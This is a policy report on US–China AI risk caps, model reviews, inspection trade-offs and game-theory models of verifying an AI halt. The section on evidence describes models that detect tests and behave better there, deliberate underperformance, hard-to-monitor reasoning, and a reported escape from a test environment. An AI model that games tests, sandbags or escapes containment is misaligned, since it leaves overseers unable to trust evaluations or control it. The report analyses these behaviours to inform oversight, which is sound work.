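The AI Futures Project has proposed that the US government appoint several outside assessors and give each of them an employee's access to the leading AI companies. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a given company's work over some coming period leads to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and require the average to stay under a cap. The proposal is for the US alone, and the AI Futures Project calls it tentative, having spent less than a week on it.

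A cap is attractive because companies could choose how to meet it. A company might pay for closer monitoring, use a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model that staff had caught trying to influence its successor's goals. A flat limit on compute does not reward any of these measures, and it slows companies down even when going faster would be safe.

To show how a cap might work, the writers suppose that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually every mental task. They put the chance of AI takeover at 75 per cent if nobody slows down. With the cap, they think it could fall to about 40 per cent while the US stays ahead of China. If three leading companies share that risk, each is allowed an average of roughly 1 per cent a month. All these inputs are illustrative judgements, and the writers say they are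 highly uncertain about them.

The arithmetic is right for 18 months. If each of three companies runs an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the chance that at least one causes a takeover is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. (The 75 per cent risk at full speed is equivalent to about 2.5 per cent per company per month.) But 18 months is how long the transition takes without a slowdown, and a cap is meant to slow companies down. If it does, they will spend longer than 18 months at 1 per cent a month, and the total risk will be higher than 42 per cent.

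| Companies and time | Total risk at 1% a month each | Monthly cap needed to keep the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| Three companies, 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| Six companies, 18 months | 66% | 0.47% |

The 30-month row adds the year that the project thinks China would need to catch up if the US halted. The last row is closer to a joint agreement because it puts three Chinese companies under the same cap. But a joint agreement should be able to aim well below 40 per cent, because the writers think the US could manage that figure on its own with China close behind.

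Even the stricter caps would be very lax by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 per cent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. The writers call that risk enormously high, but they also think getting down to it might be extremely difficult.

Assessors probably could not tell a risk of 0.5 per cent from one of 1 per cent. METR's own risk report gives no numerical estimates. If assessors did produce numbers, the result could depend on how they were weighted. Suppose two assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3 and 0.5 per cent and the third puts it at 4 per cent. With weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the average is 1.12 per cent and the company fails. With weights of 45, 45 and 10 per cent, it is 0.76 per cent and the company passes. If the third assessor were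 Chinese and the company American, a negotiation over weights would in effect be about whether Beijing could stop an American model.

The writers acknowledge that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and that a government could use such a subjective score to punish a company it disliked. Trump has already banned government work with Anthropic, so Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an American score reflected risk or politics. I think a list of specific failing results would work better than a probability in an agreement between the two countries.

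### How much the evidence can show

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. A model that recognised a test without saying so would be harder to catch. Good behaviour in a test could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test, and a reviewer can't determine which by running more tests of the same kind.

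A model can also underperform on tests, perhaps because its developer wants it to stay below a threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks reviewers could usually detect this. They could briefly train a copy of the model on the task and see whether its score jumps, or have other AI systems search the developer's records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Both methods need deep access, and the second is better at catching a dishonest company than a model that underperforms without its developer's direction.

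Reviewers often get around these problems by reading a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it is probably being tested and should act carefully, the reviewer knows to discount the result. But OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. A safety case that relies on such monitoring is weaker for a model like this, and reviewers would need to know how often the monitoring misses something.

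These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. A model that helps a tester fix a dangerous laboratory procedure has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but a reviewer learns less when a model fails to help. Evidence about safeguards against misuse is also fairly strong, because people are the ones trying to get past a filter, and the filter can work even if the model would be willing to help them. Reviewers can also establish facts about the company, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and how quickly it responded to an incident.

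The hardest claim to support is that a very capable model would not try to escape human control. Plan A's claim, that the model couldn't escape if it tried, is easier to assess, because a reviewer can check who can reach the servers, what the model can connect to and how soon someone would notice an escape attempt. Containment can still fail, as it did in July when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. The claim also stops being valid when the developer gives the model new tools or connects it to another network. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that audit findings expire automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds.

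### Who reviews models in the United States

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The test also determines which models the order covers. Developers can then give the government access for up to a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026).

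On paper this is voluntary. Another law firm's summary, Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, notes that the order explicitly disclaims any power to license models or require approval for them. But ARI says that in practice the administration regularly prevents releases under terms that are still secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework behind the order. The US government therefore seems willing to block a model's release. However, a developer can't write a good safety case against a standard it hasn't seen, and Chinese officials can't compare that standard with their own.

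Most of the government's expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it test their models, but it can only make recommendations. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out its new head in April, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they put the order into effect. The Energy Department has a narrower but steadier programme, and has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

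Outside review is also growing. The White House accord promises outside auditors, and in September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. California's 2025 law requires large developers to say how they use outside assessors, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. It isn't clear who will do this work, since ARI thinks there is no healthy market for private reviewers yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient.

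The US accepts review of its own companies, at least for hacking and some weapons risks. It has not settled whether the outcome depends on a published standard or an official's private judgement.

### Who reviews models in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the country's compulsory registration system, which includes a security assessment for developers of large language models. Chinese companies are therefore used to asking permission before a launch, a requirement American companies have mostly resisted. But the CAC mainly controls online content, and its head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A model can pass the CAC's assessment without anyone closely checking whether it could help build a weapon.

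The official framework that names more dangerous risks also has a system for grading them, but Asia Society finds no Chinese body with both the skill to assess those risks and the authority to act. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that, unlike CAISI, doesn't test models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These members have good relations with Chinese developers, but they don't appear to work with them as closely as CAISI does with American companies, or to have an equivalent way to test models under classified conditions.

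Americans are likely to doubt that any Chinese reviewer is independent. A reviewer could be independent of the developer but not of the Party, which might be enough when the Party wants an honest answer. Beijing has a strong interest in knowing whether a Chinese model could escape control. But if the leadership had already decided that a model was vital to the country, a reviewer would risk their career by failing it.

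Local governments' desire for investment could also undermine independent review. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to lower the readings. Courts later jailed them, so Beijing does punish this kind of cheating when it finds it. Reviewers who report directly to the central government would be more credible than ones who depend on the developer's home city.

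Chinese officials have reason for doubt too. CAISI is part of the department that restricts chip sales to China, and it publishes assessments of Chinese models that Beijing can easily regard as political. The removal of its head suggests the White House cares who its reviewers have worked for.

### What access gives away

Even a reviewer who assesses safety cases honestly can take secrets back to their own government. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this kind of exposure is the main reason countries rarely limit their weapons. A deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring can also reveal information that would help the other side in a war. If no level of access can catch cheating without revealing too much, the countries won't reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

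In their model, a country earns a reward for keeping to a deal and loses it if the other side discovers that it is arming in secret. The chance of discovery in any period is λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds and so becomes obvious, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. If λ is 5 per cent, better monitoring that raises τ from 20 to 80 per cent increases the chance of discovery from 24 to 81 per cent, which makes cheating much less attractive. But if the same monitoring would help the other side win a conflict, the country may do better to refuse it.

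For example, they argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it expected the US to use them in trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. So the inspections never reassured anyone. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without inspectors.

For safety cases, the trade-off is mildest with a model's weights, because a reviewer can question a model, and even train it further, on the developer's own servers without holding a copy. Searches and limits on outgoing data would make theft harder, though a reviewer with broad access to company systems might find a way around them.

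Training methods are much harder to protect. To find out whether a developer trained its model to look safe, a reviewer has to see how the training worked, and a good researcher could remember it even after a review at a secure site. An American company might tolerate this risk with an American auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but it would be less likely to do so with a Chinese government employee.

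Military systems are probably too sensitive for any foreign review. A safety case for a system that selects targets would describe the conditions in which the system fails, and an enemy could create those conditions. Both governments would want to exclude such systems. Excluding them would leave a gap, because the same model can serve both customers and the armed forces, and a government could label a model military to keep reviewers out.

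*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The two governments could not agree on a full ban, so they signed one that excluded underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Leaving out military AI would be a similar compromise. Daley also warns that better analysis can make inspections riskier for the inspected side, since data that seems harmless today may reveal much more to AI systems in a few years. He proposes monitoring that separates findings about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what leaves the building. He doesn't claim that anyone has shown this would work against a determined government.

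A review can also help the other side even when it works as intended. A reviewer who explains why a safety case failed tells the developer what to fix. This raises Sheehan's problem that some safety methods also make a model more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares this to an earlier US decision not to give Pakistan technology for locking nuclear weapons. Officials feared that with the locks, Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons closer to launch. A common rule about how much detail reviewers give when a model fails might reduce the problem, but vague feedback would make real dangers harder to fix.

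### Three ways of accepting a review

The two governments could accept independent review in very different degrees. The judgements below are for civilian models.

| Form of acceptance | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Each country uses its own reviewers and shares their conclusions | Likely, if it can withhold its classified thresholds | Likely, if it can choose what to report |
| Each recognises the other's reviews under a common method | Unlikely soon, except for a few misuse tests | Possible, after some years of joint work |
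| Foreign or international reviewers get access | Very unlikely for Chinese reviewers; possible for close allies | Very unlikely for unreleased models |

Sharing conclusions is close to what Bessent has said he expects from the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the June order gives Washington something to contribute. Beijing could contribute the results of its own assessments, once it had separated the findings on dangerous capabilities from those on political content. But neither government would have much reason to report that its best model had failed. Shared conclusions would be most useful when a reviewer found a danger that probably affected the other country's models too, because both countries would then gain from an honest warning.

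Mutual recognition would require more trust, but the two countries already practise a version of it in aviation. An agreement from 2005 and detailed procedures from 2017 allow their regulators to rely on parts of each other's work when they certify aircraft. China still grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 before the American regulator did, and kept it grounded for about a year longer. An AI agreement would need a similar right to reject a review, and a government could abuse that right to keep out a competitor's product.

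Chinese experts have at least begun to discuss the idea. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, recommends starting with joint evaluations and gradually exploring "mutual recognition of results". Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The report leaves out military AI and says it doesn't represent any country's position. It also proposes audits that protect private information, which suggests its writers know how sensitive access would be.

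Washington would probably find recognition harder to accept. Under ARI's plan, not even American private reviewers can decide whether a safety framework is adequate, so Congress is unlikely to leave that decision to Chinese reviewers. Chinese companies could also use a recognised review to argue for access to the American market. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the more capable Chinese laboratories, would be an awkward partner because the US has put it on a trade blacklist.

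American and Chinese reviewers could start by running the same harmless tests on a model whose weights are already public. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn whether their methods produce the same result. There is a Cold War precedent. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, so that each side could see how the other's instruments performed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping later arms control agreements. If the American and Chinese results didn't match, there would be no point yet in discussing whether to recognize each other's reviews.

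Access for foreign reviewers is the hardest part to imagine. British government testers have examined American models before release since 2024, so the US doesn't object to all foreign reviewers. But in 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and a Chinese reviewer would need far more access than a user has.

The US has less to gain than China from access to the other country's AI systems. American reviewers can already test most Chinese models without permission because Chinese developers publish their weights, although the reviewers can't see how the developers trained them. Chinese reviewers can't test the leading American models this way. Chinese researchers rightly argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, but Asia Society notes that Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain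 American technology. Beijing might be less keen on access if it had to be mutual, since American reviewers would then see unreleased Chinese models and the companies' internal records.

Both governments would accept international inspectors more readily than each other's officials. Both already let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear sites, but they exclude their military sites. Both also belong to the treaty banning chemical weapons, which provides for inspections at short notice. In its 1998 law implementing that treaty, Congress let the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Each government seems likely to limit AI reviewers similarly, offering at most access to a few civilian models it has chosen and keeping the right to refuse the rest.

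## What each government gains by complying and by cheating

Even if both governments let inspectors in, each would still have to consider whether it could do better by cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this question for an AI halt. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both have stopped making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, and either could secretly resume capability work (a breakout). Gan doesn't name the countries, but several of the main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example of the US and China.

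### Four possible outcomes

| What happens | Payoff to the government concerned |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause (cooperation, C) | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival never answers (unanswered breakout, T) | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

The payoffs are in arbitrary units, so only their order and the distances between them matter. Gan calculates each one by multiplying the value of what the country would have if it survives by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracting its costs. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the technology is worth another 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

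In a race, each country expects half of the control, so it gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If both pause, each still expects half, but at lower risk and cost, so it gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A successful cheater takes all the control and gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Its rival gains only survival and gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing no matter what the other does. If its rival pauses, a government gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing, and if its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

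### How much monitoring a halt needs, and how much it can afford

Monitoring helps if it can expose a cheater while the other country still has time to restart its own programme. That time is the response window, w. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a country that was cheating. The chance that a cheater gets through the whole window undetected is then e^(−mw). An undetected cheater gets T, and one that inspectors catch in time ends up in a race and gets R. Complying is at least as good as this gamble when

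m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

The logarithm measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is 12 months, monitoring has to produce about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Inspectors would then have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. That is just enough to remove the gain from cheating, because a 68 per cent chance of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0 average 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

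Monitoring also costs money, and a government won't pay more for it than it gains from the halt. If each unit of m costs a country η, the country joins only when

m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets the unit cost at 27, so the most monitoring either country will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. A halt needs a level of monitoring that meets both conditions, and one exists only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the halt is worth.

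The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the example it is, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

If both conditions are met, cheating leaves a government worse off on average, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success at the minimum level of monitoring. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the halt on monitoring, inspectors would catch a cheater within 12 months only about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would cost each country more than three times what it gains. The governments in Gan's model accept these odds because they care only about average payoffs, but real defence ministries plan for the worst case and probably wouldn't.

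### Why a pause weakens as compute grows

During an AI halt, factories can keep making chips and companies can keep installing them. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the speed of research doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models doesn't change during the halt, so a secret programme that starts in the second year, with much more compute, closes it in less time than one that starts at once.

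| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

If the leader can restart immediately, the time it has to respond equals the catch-up time. That time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries would do better to race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Plan A's pause at expert level would last five years.

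Negotiators could easily miss this when they write the rules. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which is about right at the start. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it catches up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who discover the programme after ten months would meet the treaty's standard, but the follower would already have caught up.

Gan also works out how different terms would change the date.

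| Terms | Last month in which the halt is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The halt can't start |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |

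The example assumes a three-year halt. By month 31.8, too little of it remains for a cheater to catch up, so halving the cost of monitoring keeps the halt in place for almost the full three years.

Matched safety research makes a halt safer, though it doesn't slow a cheater. Each government then has more to lose by breaking the halt and is willing to pay more for monitoring. In Gan's simulations, matched research cuts the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportion to the game's 10 per cent risk raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and shortens the necessary window to about 5.4 months. Matched research is a safety standard inside a halt, so people drafting standards may also be doing useful work for a halt.

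The table also suggests a reason to combine an AI halt with a chip halt. Catch-up time falls because compute grows, so if compute stopped growing in both countries, catch-up time would stop falling as long as everything else remained the same.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan invented the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The length of the transition, the risk of racing at full speed and the follower's lag come from the AI Futures Project's tentative example. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real halt would last.

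The result also depends on how dangerous a race is. The game's risks are milder than those in the scenario behind it, where a race carries an 80 per cent risk and a completed three-year pause 2.3 per cent. With the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, but the halt is then worth keeping only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In Gan's milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the countries gain too little from the halt to justify monitoring, and it fails almost immediately. A halt seems to need governments that fear a race enough to accept the burden of halting, but not so much that they would give in to a cheater.

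The model counts the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm to security from transparency that Coe and Vaynman describe. If including the harm from secrets exposed by inspections raised the unit cost of monitoring from 27 to more than 47, the halt couldn't start.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. An intelligence agency might suspect a breakout but be unable to prove it without revealing a source, or it might be wrong and restart a race needlessly. On the other hand, the game covers only one round of decisions. Governments that expected to renew the halt several times would have more reason to keep it.

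A cheater's gain is also unclear. In the main example, suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the three years are up. The follower overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader then restarts with far more compute and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the other country's data centres.

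### The same test for a standards agreement

Gan does not apply the formula to a standards agreement. The following illustration is this report's own, but uses his values for survival, control and development costs. Under a standards agreement both countries keep developing AI, so each spends 0.8 on development and expects half of the control. If common standards cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.4 to 0.3, complying is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.3 to each country, compared with 1.0 for a race without standards.

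A country cheats by ignoring the standards while its rival follows them. Suppose this raises the risk to 0.35 and gives the cheater a somewhat larger share of control.

| Cheater's share of control | Cheating pays | Complying pays | Response window needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.28 | 1.30 | None, because nobody wants to cheat |
| 60% | 1.41 | 1.30 | About 28 months |

At 55 per cent the cheater gets 0.65 × (1 + 2.2) − 0.8 = 1.28, slightly less than it would get by complying. The agreement needs no monitoring, because the extra danger harms the cheater more than the extra control benefits it. Cheating becomes the better choice at just under 56 per cent.

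At 60 per cent, the payoff from cheating is 1.41, and the window has to be 27 × ln(0.41/0.30)/0.30, or about 28 months. That is four times as long as the halt needed, even though inspectors would need only a 27 per cent chance of catching a cheater, compared with 32 per cent for the halt. The standards need a longer window because they are worth only 0.3 to each country, while the halt was worth 1.5, so the governments will pay for only a fifth as much monitoring. A country that discovered after two years that its rival had ignored the rules would be very unlikely to have time to recover its position.

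Checking compliance with safety standards might cost less than watching for secret data centres. If it cost a quarter as much, the window at 60 per cent would fall to about seven months.

A standards deal is therefore easy to keep only while a country gains little by cheating. Skipping a three-week test for help with biological weapons is unlikely to raise a country's share of control by six percentage points. Ignoring a rule that kept the best models out of use for a year might well do so. Standards that reduce the risk further can hold even when cheating brings a larger share of control. If they cut the risk to 0.2, and one country's cheating raised it to 0.3, the payoff would be 1.6 for complying and 1.58 for cheating with a 60 per cent share.

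A country that is cheated also loses less under standards than under a halt, because it doesn't have to stop its own programme. At 60 per cent, the honest country gets 0.89 under standards, not much worse than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Under a halt it would get 0.6. This alone makes standards easier to accept for a government that distrusts its rival.

A standard that only the leader adopts can increase the risk to the world, though. Gan simulates a ceiling on monthly risk, similar to the cap that the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies. The leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the risk to the world rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the ceiling slows the leader most when models are very capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. When the leader instead moves a quarter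 of its compute from serving customers to safety research, without slowing down, the risk to the world falls to 57 per cent. Sheehan's parallel approach therefore seems safer with standards that don't slow the leader. A standard that holds back the most capable models needs the other country to adopt it too.

### How far behind is China?

The length of the response window and the claim that the US can't safely pause alone both depend on how far China lags behind the US in AI. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones.

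Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated the lag at about six and a half months by December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers were getting better at preventing distillation.

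Other reports describe the two countries as almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model in July at a fraction of the cost.

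These reports conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can represent many months of work. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a programming test that CAISI had never published. Models look alike on easy tests, such as one in which Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop and most got full marks for function.

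The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro appeared to be only two months behind. CAISI says it committed to its own tests before seeing the results, which is good practice. Beijing may still discount CAISI's figure as political, but Epoch AI's average is close to it.

Researchers who agree on models' scores can still disagree about how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so there is often no American model with the same score as a given Chinese one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can use the next American model above that score, use the next one below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results. Epoch AI's data on open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, shows how much the method can matter. These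 models have been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026, with a gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index. But Epoch AI says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months.

Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the models that companies in the two countries have released. Either country could have a better model that is still unreleased.

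### Would a paused America soon be overtaken?

80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". This suggests that if China is six months behind and the US stops, China will catch up in six months.

If American companies stopped developing AI, Chinese companies would probably take longer to catch up than the length of the American lead suggests, because they learn a lot from American companies. They distil American models, use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and may steal others. The closer they got, the less they would have left to copy. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to catch up, even though it estimates the American lead at only four to eight months.

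Gan gives a formula for how long the follower takes to catch up after the leader stops. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed, its catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the raw lead. Without any copying, the catch-up time equals the raw lead. If u is 3.9, so copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, the catch-up time is twice the raw lead. But Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 80 per cent from it, so his model isn't independent evidence that China would need a year.

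Some evidence suggests that a joint halt would be worth keeping for a shorter time. 80,000 Hours says the US has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, and both countries use their compute equally well, Chinese research on its own would run at about a quarter of the American speed. Gan uses 13 per cent in his main example, but he also works out a case with 27 per cent. In that case the follower catches up in 9.1 months, and a joint halt is worth keeping only until month 8, rather than month 18.9.

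Copying is clearly important, whatever its exact share. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. American developers could therefore delay China's catch-up by making their models harder to copy. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying adds almost three months to the follower's catch-up time.

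If America paused, it would probably stay ahead for nine months to a year. A three-month pause would shrink its lead, while an indefinite one would eventually erase it. Slowing down puts the lead at much less risk than stopping. In the main example, the leader stays ahead even if it cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. If Chinese research ran at a quarter of the American speed, the leader would need to devote about 3 per cent. Near either minimum, however, its lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

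In Gan's simulations, a one-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent if the US pauses alone and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both countries pause. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, and a two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to reach superhuman scientific AI can end the danger from the other country's systems. If it can't, the risk is still 79 per cent after a two-year joint pause, because the other country's AI development remains dangerous.

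Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other advantages, such as talented researchers, plentiful electricity and data, matter little over the length of a pause, though people who say America can't pause often point to them. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but extra power doesn't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Qian's argument seems right for a one-year pause, but a halt lasting decades would give China time to turn some of these advantages into better AI.

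Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. If officials never name a figure, they can always say the US should get further ahead first.

### Why the leader and the follower value a freeze differently

A halt would preserve America's lead but prevent the US from extending it. If export controls are causing China to fall further behind, a halt would stop that, but it would also keep China from catching up. Which country gains more depends on what happens when the halt ends.

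Gan assumes that a halt leaves each country with the share of control it would have had in a race. If the leader would win 60 per cent in a race, it also gets 60 per cent under a halt, and it gains slightly more from the halt than the follower does. Plan A would leave the two countries with more equal shares. Gan doesn't calculate that case, but it is easy to do with his payoffs.

| How the halt ends, if the leader would win 60% of a race | Leader's gain over racing | Follower's gain over racing |
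|---|---|---|
| With shares of 60 and 40 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| With equal shares | 1.26 | 1.74 |

Washington should therefore want a halt that preserves the US lead, and Beijing should want one that lets China catch up before it ends. The terms for ending a halt are likely to be as hard to negotiate as the terms for starting it.

In Gan's model, the wider American lead that McGuire wants would have two opposite effects. It would give the leader more time to respond to cheating, which makes a halt easier to keep. But if it also means the follower would do worse in a race, and the halt preserves those unequal shares, the follower gains less by complying and has more reason to risk a breakout. With shares of 60 and 40 and an unchanged response window, the halt is worth keeping only until month 2.9. Gan doesn't estimate which effect is stronger.

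Anthropic also wants a wider lead, for a different reason. In a May policy memo reported by Domino Theory, it argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group replied that Beijing will be less willing to talk about safety if Americans publicly attribute China's progress to theft and exploiting loopholes.

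The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact. This would give Beijing a good reason to sign, but it would also make a halt harder to keep, because more compute would help China catch up faster in secret. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At his standard monitoring cost, the halt couldn't start. Looser controls would do less harm to a standards agreement whose rules delayed developers only slightly, since neither country would have much reason to break it.

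The leader's own view of the danger probably matters most. Suppose an American president expects the US to win 75 per cent of the control in a race and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. With the same values for survival, control and costs, racing has an expected value of 0.9 × 4 − 0.8 = 2.8. A risk-free halt that ended in a tie would be worth 3 − 0.2, also 2.8. A president who thought the risk of racing was any lower would prefer to race. If he put the risk at 40 per cent, racing would be worth only 1.6 and he should prefer the halt.

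Trump plays down the risk of AI and thinks America is well ahead, which is consistent with his reluctance to halt development. Better inspections wouldn't change his mind, because they only reassure a government that already wants a halt.

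## Whether a halt on AI training and research could be verified

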